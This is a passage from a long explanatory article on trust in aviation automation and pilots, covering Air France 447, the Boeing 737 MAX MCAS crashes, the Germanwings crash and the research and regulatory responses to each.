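| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The right-seat copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up, and a stall warning soon sounds twice, briefly |
| 2:10:16 | The left-seat copilot says, "we've lost the speeds" |
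| 2:10:36 | The left airspeed display recovers. The aircraft has climbed from 35,000 to about 37,000 feet and lost about 50 knots |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The right-seat copilot selects full thrust and keeps pulling |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Seconds later the warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

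A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. None of the three pilots mentioned a stall, and the aircraft stayed in one until it hit the ocean.

The BEA simulated how the aircraft would have flown without pilot input for the first 49 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. It would have banked gradually, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The pilot's inputs therefore caused the climb that led to the stall. Still, the crew couldn't have left the controls alone for long. Thrust had stayed slightly below what level flight needed, and in the active control mode, an A330 can slow to a stall without anybody touching the stick.

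### Why the automation left the crew worse placed

An autopilot without reliable airspeed data should not keep flying the aircraft, so designing it to disconnect was reasonable. But the loss of that data also switched the flight computers to a mode without the kind of stall protection that helped the captain on the Hudson. The pilots had to start flying by hand just as they lost the system that would have limited their mistakes.

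The crew also had poor information. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but the messages on the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times. When it returned just before the long warning, its bars indicated a climb.

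The stall warning became misleading. It depends on the angle at which the air meets the wing, and the computers reject that measurement when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots. In flight, a reading that low would normally mean a faulty sensor, but in this stall the airspeed readings did fall below 60 knots, and the warning stopped. When the copilot pushed the nose down, the angle measurement became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice, he then pulled up and the warning stopped.

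In the BEA's view, the pilot flying may have believed, as many pilots did, that the aircraft could not stall, and he may have followed the flight director. If so, he trusted the stall protection and the flight director too much and the stall warning too little, all within a minute. In similar incidents, almost all the crews who heard the stall warning had thought it surprising and irrelevant, partly because turbulence can set it off briefly in cruise. The pilot died in the crash, so his beliefs can only be inferred, and the recorders did not store even the airspeed on his display.

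The copilots were also unsure who was leading. The captain had asked the younger copilot whether he was qualified to stand in as captain, but did not name him as relief in front of the older one. The older copilot, who had a management post at the airline's operations centre, gradually took the lead without anyone transferring command. He told his colleague several times to descend, but gave him no target. At 2:11:37 he took over the controls, and the younger man took them back almost immediately. Neither properly announced the change. Each pilot on an A330 has a separate sidestick and cannot easily see the other's inputs.

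The BEA did not find a fault in the captain's handover that would have changed the outcome if corrected, though clearer command might have helped. When he returned, he had two minutes and 46 seconds to understand a situation his colleagues could not explain. The BEA thought only an exceptionally determined crew who understood what was happening could perhaps have recovered.

### Bainbridge's ironies

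In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of handover 26 years before the crash. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. She argued that a designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The operators must also monitor the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

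Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator adjusts an industrial plant smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching a machine do the work, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

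Diagnosing faults also becomes harder without practice, because people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often and remember little from a classroom if they never apply it. They also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, but the captain of flight 447 had no time to do this.

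She cited monitoring experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can do this monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise in a simulator if that was impractical. She also suggested teaching general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. For failures that allow a little time, operators could learn a response so thoroughly that it gives them a chance to think. Airbus had a procedure like this for unreliable airspeed, in which pilots switched off the automatic systems and set a known pitch and thrust.

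She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She also expected dangerous systems to keep human operators, partly because the public would not accept such systems without them. On her account, passengers' insistence on having pilots can keep them in the cockpit, but it doesn't maintain their skills.

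Her paper supports its argument with earlier studies, not a new test. About 30 years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies from three fields to check whether the problems remained. Technology had become faster and more reliable, but the ironies persisted.

### What pilots forget

Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to decline, but experiments with pilots support her more strongly on mental skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study that trained pilots to fly on instruments and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots largely kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they became much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

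Casner and colleagues tested whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who fly all the time. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, flew arrivals and approaches in a simulator. Only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automatic aids off, but the group flew reasonably well by hand. During arrivals, the pilots strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude in 10 per cent of cases when flying manually and 2 per cent on autopilot, but with so few pilots the difference was not statistically significant.

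The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the approach. Casner told Inside Science that pilots had to build and update a picture of the flight in their heads, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

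In one test that resembled flight 447, the researchers blocked the simulated airspeed system so that every airspeed display was wrong. All 16 pilots noticed a problem and 15 diagnosed it, but 15 also followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, which the Air France copilot did not do, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two stall warnings before they resolved the problem, and the others had between four and 13.

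These results show weak skills more clearly than they show a decline. Nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, and the study had no comparison group who had flown without automation, so some of the tested pilots may never have been good at diagnosing instrument faults. The test was also harsher than a real flight, because the researchers had switched off the system that reports instrument failures and told the other pilot in the cockpit not to offer advice.

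Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more during the session had more stall warnings in the airspeed test, with a correlation of 0.76. Pilots who stop following the automation may lose the ability to do its work, or some people may be less attentive in general, and 16 pilots are too few to tell which explanation is right.

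The Air France copilot's first mistake was in flying by hand. He made abrupt control inputs that were far too large for high altitude, where the wing's angle to the oncoming air in normal cruise is already close to the angle that triggers the stall warning. Casner and colleagues found that manual skills last, but their finding covers only skills that pilots had once learned well, and they did not test hand flying in cruise. Neither Air France copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they knew to expect them.

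The accident is therefore better evidence of missing training than of lost skill, though lost skill may also have contributed. According to the BEA, an internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots handled their aircraft poorly. Long flights give pilots little practice even at ordinary manoeuvres. In the 30 days before the accident, the copilot who was flying had logged 61 hours but only one landing.

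### How reliable the last defence is

Passengers who accept automation only if a pilot can take over, like most of those in Tam's survey, are relying on the automation to fail seldom and on the pilot to usually cope when it does. Suppose that an autopilot hands over unexpectedly on one flight in 10,000, and that crews mishandle one such handover in 1,000, causing an accident. The risk is then one accident in ten million flights. If engineers reduce unexpected handovers to one flight in 100,000, but crews are now out of practice and mishandle one in 100, the risk is the same.

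Nobody knows the true figure for handovers like the one on flight 447, but the BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s and similar A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe limits, and these cases would qualify as successful interventions in a count like NASA's. Yet no crew appears to have carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four did not recognise that the airspeed was unreliable. The crews mostly kept the aircraft steady or descended until the readings came back.

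Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that the probes could ice up, but they took some comfort from such cases. They considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no aircraft had strayed far from its path. Thirteen incidents without a loss of control are weak evidence for that, since at the usual 95 per cent confidence level they are compatible with crews losing control in as many as one case in five. The more useful warning from these incidents was that crews were not using the procedure.

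The BEA described a deeper weakness in relying on pilots as a backup. Designers had assumed that a surprised crew would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right checklist. The surprised crew of flight 447 failed to steady the aircraft, which made it impossible to diagnose the fault and find the right checklist. A second pilot is also less of a safeguard when both pilots are confused in the same way.

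Passengers still have good reason to want a pilot, since the autopilot had disconnected and only a person could have flown the aircraft. But trust in a pilot, like any other trust, should match how reliable the pilot is. A pilot's licence and total hours, which passengers don't see, are poor evidence of how that pilot would handle a sudden failure at 35,000 feet.

### New probes, new training and a manslaughter verdict

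Air France replaced the probes on its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off, and finished the rest by 11 June. European regulators then banned the old model from the A330 and A340 and allowed the newer version in only one of the three positions.

That summer, Air France added a simulator session that included unreliable airspeed in cruise, high-altitude flying without the normal protections, and the approach to a stall. From March 2010, the captain had to name the relief copilot, who would sit in the left seat while the other copilot flew. The BEA made 41 recommendations, including that regulators build surprise into training, review how the stall warning behaves at very low speeds, and consider requiring a display of the wing's angle to the oncoming air.

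It is harder to tell whether pilots now cope better. In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because they kept rehearsing the same few faults. After the accident, EASA's test pilots simulated the blocked probes and confirmed the failure's existing classification as "major", well short of "catastrophic". But the test pilots presumably knew what to expect, while much of the difficulty on flight 447 came from surprise.

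French courts took 17 years to reach a criminal conviction. In 2023, a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France of manslaughter. It found that they had made mistakes, but it could not be certain that those mistakes had caused the crash. It did hold them liable under civil law, according to Gazeta News' *Justiça francesa condena Airbus e Air France por acidente de 2009* (2026). The appeal, heard between September and December 2025, was a new trial that examined the evidence from scratch, as Republic World explains in *Paris Appeals Court Finds Airbus, Air France Guilty of Corporate Manslaughter*.

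On 21 May 2026, the appeal court convicted both companies and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. It found them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. Prosecutors had focused on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier incidents, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*. Both companies said they would appeal again, the Associated Press reported in *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). That appeal would concern points of law rather than what happened in the cockpit.

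The court's wording goes further than the BEA's findings, which include the pilots' inputs among the causes. The two are compatible if the companies were responsible for putting an unprepared crew in that position. On that view, an airline that offers passengers a pilot as the last defence also has a duty to keep that pilot able to do the job. A Paris criminal court took a similar view in September 2026, when it convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair over a 2014 crash in Mali that killed 116 people. HotNews reports in *O companie aviatică din Europa găsită vinovată pentru omor din culpă* that the judges rejected some of the prosecution's arguments about training, but found that the crew had not flown enough refresher flights after a period of inactivity.

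## The Boeing 737 MAX and the system its pilots were not told about

On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to hold it up. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had left MCAS out of its pilot manuals and training.

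### How MCAS worked

The MAX is a 737 with larger engines. Boeing's tests showed that the new engines and their casings would push the nose up at a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, gives two reasons why this mattered. Certification rules do not allow the control column to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, and Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

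MCAS countered the effect by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabiliser. They then trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser until they no longer have to hold the column. The further the stabiliser is out of trim, the harder they have to pull, and past a certain point the elevator cannot overcome the stabiliser.

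MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees a second, so a full movement took about nine seconds. When the angle fell again, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the angle still seemed too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again.

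In a real approach to a stall, the nose would come down, the angle of attack would fall and MCAS would stop. With a faulty sensor, the reading stayed high whatever the aircraft did, so the cycle repeated. Two full activations without correction could push the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column, a pilot's most natural reaction, interrupted nose-down electric trim. Boeing had to disable this feature while MCAS was operating, so pulling back did not stop MCAS.

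The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, so it had no second reading to compare with the first. The two flight computers alternated from one flight to the next, and each used the sensor on its own side. The Trident's automatic landing system had already compared three channels in the 1960s.

### Lion Air flight 610

Mechanics replaced the Lion Air aircraft's left sensor the day before the crash. An American repair company had most likely miscalibrated the replacement, which read about 21 degrees too high.

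On the next flight, a different crew got the aircraft safely to Jakarta. The left stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off at take-off and did not stop. Once the flaps were up, MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose, and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. MCAS had activated 12 times in three minutes and 40 seconds when the captain turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed the aircraft with a hand-turned wheel for the rest of the flight.

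The captain reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on, but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The mechanics in Jakarta and the crew of flight 610 therefore lacked the most useful facts about the fault.

Flight 610 left with the same bad sensor. For more than five minutes, the captain trimmed the nose back up each time MCAS lowered it, while the first officer struggled to find and complete the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which was only one symptom of the fault. The captain then handed over the controls without explaining what he had been doing. In the last 54 seconds of the recording, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 24 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about ten. He ended up pulling with 103 pounds of force, above the certification limit of 75 pounds for short periods with both hands.

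KNKT also listed the crew's handling, communication and use of checklists among the contributing factors, and noted that similar weaknesses had appeared in training. The captain had kept the aircraft level by trimming for long enough, so a better-coordinated crew might have survived, but he had no way of knowing that this trimming was the only thing preventing a dive.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

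The Ethiopian crew had better information. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA required new instructions in the MAX flight manual for pilots to use the cutout switches if a false angle-of-attack reading caused repeated nose-down trim. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), shows that the crew tried this.

Just after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. After the flaps were up and the autopilot had disconnected, MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds. The captain pulled with more than 90 pounds of force and then trimmed the nose partway back up. MCAS activated again, and about 13 seconds later the first officer suggested using the cutout switches. The captain agreed, and the next MCAS command did not move the stabiliser.

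The aircraft was still badly out of trim, and both pilots had to keep pulling. The first officer tried the hand-turned wheel and said it was not working. The engines had stayed near take-off power, and the aircraft was now above its maximum speed. At such speeds, the force of the air on the tail can make the wheel very hard to turn.

About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later. The nose dropped even though the crew were pulling with up to 110 pounds of force.

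The investigators disagreed about how much of this to attribute to the crew. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian finding that the probable cause was "repetitive and uncommanded" nose-down inputs from MCAS. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report* says this finding focuses solely on MCAS, and adds that the American and French agencies took the highly unusual step of publishing separate comments. The recorded data support the Ethiopian finding, because without MCAS the stabiliser would not have moved so far. They also raise the question of why the crew left the power so high, since slowing down would have made the aircraft easier to control.

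A pilot in command can correct the automation only with enough information, time and physical control. The Lion Air captain had physical control but didn't know what was pushing the nose down. The Ethiopian crew found the right switches within a minute, but by then they could not move the stabiliser by hand. The crew who landed in Jakarta lacked information at first, but kept control long enough to work out what to do with help from a third pilot.

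### The three-second assumption

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and relied on pilots to deal with it. Following FAA guidance, the company assumed that they would respond correctly within three seconds, trim away the force on the column, and use the cutout switches if the movement continued.

| Flight | First response to MCAS | Use of the cutout switches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
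| Lion Air to Jakarta | Pulled the column within 2 to 3 seconds | After 3 minutes 40 seconds | Landed |
| Lion Air 610 | Pulled the column in under 2 seconds, trimmed after 10 | Never | Crashed |
| Ethiopian 302 | Pulled the column, trimmed after about 12 seconds | About 15 seconds into the second activation | Crashed |

An assumption about reaction time is of little use unless it specifies which reaction. Both Lion Air crews responded within the assumed three seconds if pulling the column counts as a response, but they were reacting to a heavy column and took far longer to understand the cause, or never did.

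Boeing's simulator tests had made the problem easier to recognise. After the crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed Boeing's safety analysis and explained in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* that Boeing had made the stabiliser move and watched how pilots responded. Boeing did not simulate the bad sensor that would cause the movement in real life, so the test pilots did not also have to deal with a stick shaker and warnings about airspeed and altitude.

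Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development, raising its limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The sources conflict on whether pilots tested a failure of the stronger version. KNKT found that Boeing had simulated an unwanted movement only up to 0.6 degrees. The NTSB states that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change and did not change its classification. Neither account describes a test of repeated activations. Boeing's pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed crews would fully correct the trim each time.

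Because of that assumption about the pilots, Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major". That level allows a probability of up to one in 100,000 per flight hour and does not require the most rigorous analyses, so Boeing could rely on a single sensor. The next level, "hazardous", allows up to one in ten million and would generally have meant using two sensors.

The angle-of-attack sensors had a good record. Boeing knew of 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, or about one every ten million hours, and they were mostly caused by angle-of-attack failures. The standard for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours. For the risk of a crash from this cause to meet that standard, crews could have mishandled at most one such failure in 100.

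Investigators describe three flights on which a bad sensor set off MCAS, and two of them crashed. Three flights are very few, but at the 95 per cent confidence level they imply that crews would fail at least 9 per cent of the time. This estimate may be too pessimistic if other crews dealt with brief activations that nobody recorded as MCAS. But the one successful crew had an extra pilot, so a normal crew of two might fail more often.

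### What the regulator and the pilots could check

The FAA relied on Boeing to find problems like these. Since 2009, it had authorised Boeing to appoint employees to do some certification work on the agency's behalf. A regulator cannot run every test itself, so it must delegate some, but it can judge a manufacturer's work only if it receives the relevant documents. Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the stronger MCAS and updated one description of the system, but it did not update the safety assessment for the stabiliser. KNKT concluded that the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change.

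The FAA knew that pilots would not learn about MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing proposed removing mentions of it from the flight manual and from the list of differences between the MAX and earlier 737s, and the FAA accepted. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that crews should not expect to encounter it in normal flying, and that the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser covered an MCAS failure.

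The crew who reached Jakarta lend this argument some support, since they used that checklist without having heard of MCAS. But the checklist was for continuous stabiliser movement, and MCAS stopped and started. Pilots could also have mistaken MCAS for speed trim, another system that moves the stabiliser automatically in normal flight on a 737. The stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning. An alert that the two sensors disagreed would have helped, but a software error had disabled it on the Lion Air aircraft, and neither Boeing nor the FAA had noticed the error before the MAX entered service.

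Pilots could not calibrate their trust in MCAS because they did not know it existed. They trusted the aircraft as a whole, largely because they knew the older 737, but that model did not have MCAS, so its record could not show whether MCAS was safe. Passengers had even less information and relied on the certificate. They had good reason to trust certification in general, but the MAX did not justify that trust. By KNKT's estimate, the whole MAX fleet had flown only about 500,000 hours when flight 610 crashed, far too few to show whether the design was safe.

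### Oxygen masks and the spread of distrust

After a failure, passengers may lose trust in parts of an aircraft that worked properly. In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, Winter, Rice and Reid tested this with 98 people from European countries, recruited online. Participants imagined a four-hour flight. In one version, the oxygen masks dropped and the pilot announced that the automation had made a mistake and there was no emergency. In the other, nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, from −3 to +3, their trust in the automation behind the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back video screen.

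People who read about the masks gave lower trust ratings across the five devices, a difference that chance would produce only about three times in 1,000. Whether people had read about the masks accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in their average trust. Winter and colleagues report that trust in most of the other devices fell nearly as far as trust in the masks. The test for a difference between the devices was inconclusive, so trust in the masks may still have fallen more.

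A replication suggests that they did. In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) gave the same scenario to 94 Americans. The failure now accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in average trust, and the size of the drop clearly differed between devices. A second experiment, with 120 Americans, replaced the aircraft with a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was nearly full. Trust in other equipment, such as the brakes and power steering, also fell. In both experiments, people who said they felt more negative when automation fails lost more trust. Age, gender, education and income did not predict the loss in either.

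Winter and colleagues call the spread of distrust "to some extent, illogical", because the devices are independent. A video screen and a landing gear do work independently, but the same airline maintains both, so a fault in one could be a sign of poor maintenance. The MAX's systems were also more closely connected than most passengers would have guessed. One bad sensor corrupted the airspeed and altitude displays, set off the stick shaker and activated MCAS. Some loss of trust beyond MCAS was justified, because the crashes exposed a weakness in how Boeing and the FAA assessed risk, and the NTSB was concerned that manufacturers had made similar assumptions about pilots when designing other aircraft.

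Participants in these experiments gave their ratings after imagining a flight, and those ratings may not predict bookings. Full cabins on the MAX would not prove that passengers trust it either. Some may not know which aircraft they are on, because the airline can change it after they have booked, and others may have had no good alternative. A fairer test would compare bookings on MAXs and older 737s on the same routes, at similar times and prices.

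### The redesigned MAX

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX for 20 months. Rice and Winter, writing in Undark after the crashes, pointed out that engineers can reprogram an automated system not to repeat an error, whereas people tend to repeat their mistakes. Boeing reprogrammed MCAS, but not before flight 302 crashed, and in the months between the two crashes the main protection was an instruction to pilots.

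According to the Boeing statement in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, the new MCAS compares both sensors and activates only if they agree. It responds to a false reading at most once, and pilots can always overcome it with the column. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but it doesn't have to, because MCAS can stay off and leave the flying to the crew. Both sensors could still fail in the same way, as two did on the A320 that crashed off France in 2008, and MCAS could then activate when it shouldn't. The limits on repetition and force protect against that.

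In September 2019, the NTSB also recommended changes to how the FAA certifies aircraft. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert a failure could set off when they predict how pilots will respond, and the FAA to develop better methods for testing those predictions. An American law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can act on safety-critical controls without a pilot's command, and gives the FAA more say over which company employees do certification work.

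By the end of 2024, the MAX had been back in service for four years without another fatal crash. But in January of that year, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Everyone survived. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place, a manufacturing fault unrelated to MCAS. In response, the FAA capped production at 38 MAXs a month. In September 2025, it began to let Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for some MAXs again, a task the agency had taken back in 2019, and in October it raised the production cap to 42 a month.

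## Germanwings 9525 and risks that come from the pilot

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. No fault in the aircraft contributed to the crash, and the autopilot followed his settings until impact. The crash shows that a pilot can also be a source of danger, although passengers who want one on board mostly think of the pilot as protection against automation failures.

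### Ten minutes behind a locked door

The BEA's *Final Report* (2016) describes how the captain left the cockpit just after the aircraft had levelled off at 38,000 feet on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Within half a minute, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. Over the next ten minutes, he did not respond to 11 calls from controllers or to the calls and knocks from the cabin. Someone struck the door violently, but it held. A ground proximity warning sounded for the last 25 seconds, but the system could not take control of the aircraft.

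Airlines reinforced cockpit doors after the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Cabin crew can open the door with an emergency code if the pilots have collapsed, but a pilot inside can block the code, which keeps out the crew as well as a hijacker who has learned it. The BEA found that the authorities who introduced these doors had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit.

The co-pilot was 27 and had suffered severe depression in 2008 and 2009. The airline group's medical centre knew this and renewed his medical certificate every year, on the condition that it would become invalid if the depression returned. In December 2014 he became ill again and began seeing several doctors. Two weeks before the crash, one of them diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. The doctors gave him sick notes, but he did not pass all of them on to the airline.

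The co-pilot's instructors had rated his flying above standard, and none of the pilots who flew with him in those months reported any concern. In Lee and See's terms, his colleagues had good evidence of his performance but no evidence that his purpose had changed.

The captain's life was at stake, as were the passengers', but he could not reach the controls. Sharing the risk with a pilot protects passengers only when the person in control wants to live and is fit to act, and on most flights passengers have to assume both.

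### How rare deliberate crashes are

The BEA searched its own records and ICAO's for earlier cases since 1980, excluding terrorism, and found 12 events. Not all were deliberate. One involved a flight attendant with acute anxiety, and in others a healthy pilot landed safely after a colleague became disturbed. In five passenger crashes, a pilot's actions were the cause or investigators could not rule this out: Japan Airlines in 1982, Royal Air Maroc in 1994, SilkAir in 1997, EgyptAir in 1999 and LAM Mozambique in 2013. These crashes killed 422 people.

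The LAM and Germanwings crashes both happened between 2007 and 2016. Holbrook used Boeing's count of 244 million jet departures for that decade. That gives one deliberate crash per 122 million flights, or about 4 per cent of the one-in-five-million chance of a fatal accident that Holbrook and colleagues cite. With only two events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 34 million to one in a billion. This count excludes Malaysia Airlines flight 370, which disappeared in 2014. Including it would raise the estimate to one in 81 million.

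American studies give figures that look much higher. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster* attributes 24 of 7,244 fatal aircraft accidents between 1993 and 2012, or 0.33 per cent, to suicide by pilots. But this is a share of fatal accidents rather than of flights, and most of those accidents did not involve airlines. *Aircraft-Assisted Pilot Suicides in the General Aviation Increased for One-Year Period* examined 14 such suicides from the years around 2001, all in general aviation, which covers private flying and most other non-airline flying. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* found that these suicides rose from 0.46 per cent of fatal American accidents in the five years before the crash to 0.66 per cent in the two years after, but those shares represent six and three cases, too few to show an increase.

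A passenger who refuses to fly because of Germanwings is therefore trusting pilots too little.

### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. The second person could be a flight attendant. EASA (2015) called the recommendation temporary. It was never a binding European rule, but all German airlines adopted it.

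The BEA noted that an attendant in the cockpit could open the door, and that another person's presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrowed state of mind. It also warned that the practice creates a security risk by letting one more person into the cockpit, and that it can't prevent every deliberate crash. On the Royal Air Maroc and Japan Airlines flights, a second pilot at the controls could not overcome the captain's actions, and an attendant would have even less chance of doing so.

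In July 2016, after asking airlines and others how the recommendation had worked, EASA relaxed it and let each airline decide from its own risk assessment. EASA reversed that decision in May 2026, and its *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) again recommends two people in the cockpit at all times, because experience in countries such as the United States, China and Japan had not revealed risks that outweighed the danger of a pilot locked outside. EASA says its main aim this time is to protect flights if a pilot falls ill while alone in the cockpit. The recommendation is still not mandatory. It exempts cockpits without a spare seat and flights with fewer than two cabin crew, and national authorities may accept other measures that are equally safe.

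### Finding pilots who are unwell

A European task force concluded in July 2015 that medical checks offered more room for improvement than cockpit doors. It recommended a psychological evaluation of all airline pilots before they entered service, random drug and alcohol tests, better training for the doctors who certify pilots, and support programmes in which pilots can confide in other pilots. By 2026, EASA counted psychological support and peer programmes among existing safeguards.

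The BEA wanted closer follow-up of pilots with a history of mental illness, but most of the specialists it consulted opposed extensive psychiatric tests for everyone. Serious psychosis is rare, its onset is impossible to predict, and patients can hide it. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster* cites a survey in which 4.1 per cent of pilots had thought about self-harm or about being better off dead in the previous two weeks. At that rate, a test based on the survey's question would pick out about 1,800 of 44,000 pilots, nearly all of whom would never endanger a flight. Many pilots would also stop answering honestly if the answer could end their careers.

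Regulators accept some risk that a pilot will collapse, because the other pilot can take over. The BEA argued that this reasoning fails for a pilot who might crash on purpose, and that the acceptable risk in that case should be at least 100 times lower. It admitted this may be hard to achieve.

The BEA, the French agency that investigated the crash, considered why pilots keep quiet about mental illness. The Germanwings co-pilot had borrowed about €41,000 for his training and had no insurance against the loss of his future income. The BEA recommended that airlines reduce the financial harm to pilots who lose their licence. It also asked for clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, because German doctors could face up to a year in prison for doing so and the exception for imminent danger was vague. Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States already let some pilots fly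 on approved antidepressants under medical supervision, which gives a depressed pilot less reason to go untreated or take the medicine in secret.

### Who should be able to overrule the pilot

Investigators considered ways for the crew to open the cockpit door from outside against the wishes of the pilot inside, such as a fingerprint reader. The BEA recommended none of them, because it considered hijackers a greater threat than suicidal pilots.

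A 2012 incident on a JetBlue flight supports that caution. The captain began to talk incoherently about religion, then left the cockpit. The first officer brought in an off-duty captain to help and kept the door shut when the flight's captain tried to return using his code. Passengers restrained him, and the aircraft landed safely in Texas. A fingerprint reader that let any crew member in could have saved the Germanwings flight, but it could also have let the JetBlue captain back into the cockpit.

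Automation that overruled the pilot would raise the same problem and make it harder to solve. Engineers could design an aircraft that prevented the pilot from flying it into a mountain, but they would have to decide whether the pilot could switch this protection off. A pilot who meant to crash could use the switch, but without one, no crew could stop the system when it acted on bad data, as MCAS did. A system that allowed descents only towards runways would also have prevented Sullenberger from landing on the Hudson.

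Another option is to let someone on the ground take control. That person would have to judge the pilot's intentions remotely and within minutes. A fast descent without radio contact can also mean that the cabin has lost pressure and the pilots are busy saving the aircraft. Better data would help with that judgment. The Germanwings aircraft was transmitting the altitude its co-pilot had selected, but French controllers' screens did not yet display it. However, a link that let the ground override a pilot would attract hackers, and criminals could threaten or bribe the people who operated it. Someone who broke into the link might also reach many aircraft at once, without having to board one as a hijacker does.

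Even an override that prevented every deliberate crash would save only about one airliner per 122 million flights, so to be worthwhile it would have to cause crashes less often than that. A system that just met the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would do so, causing one crash per 500 million two-hour flights. But that limit applies to equipment faults, and nobody can calculate the probability of an attack on the link in the same way.

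### Pilots who are too tired

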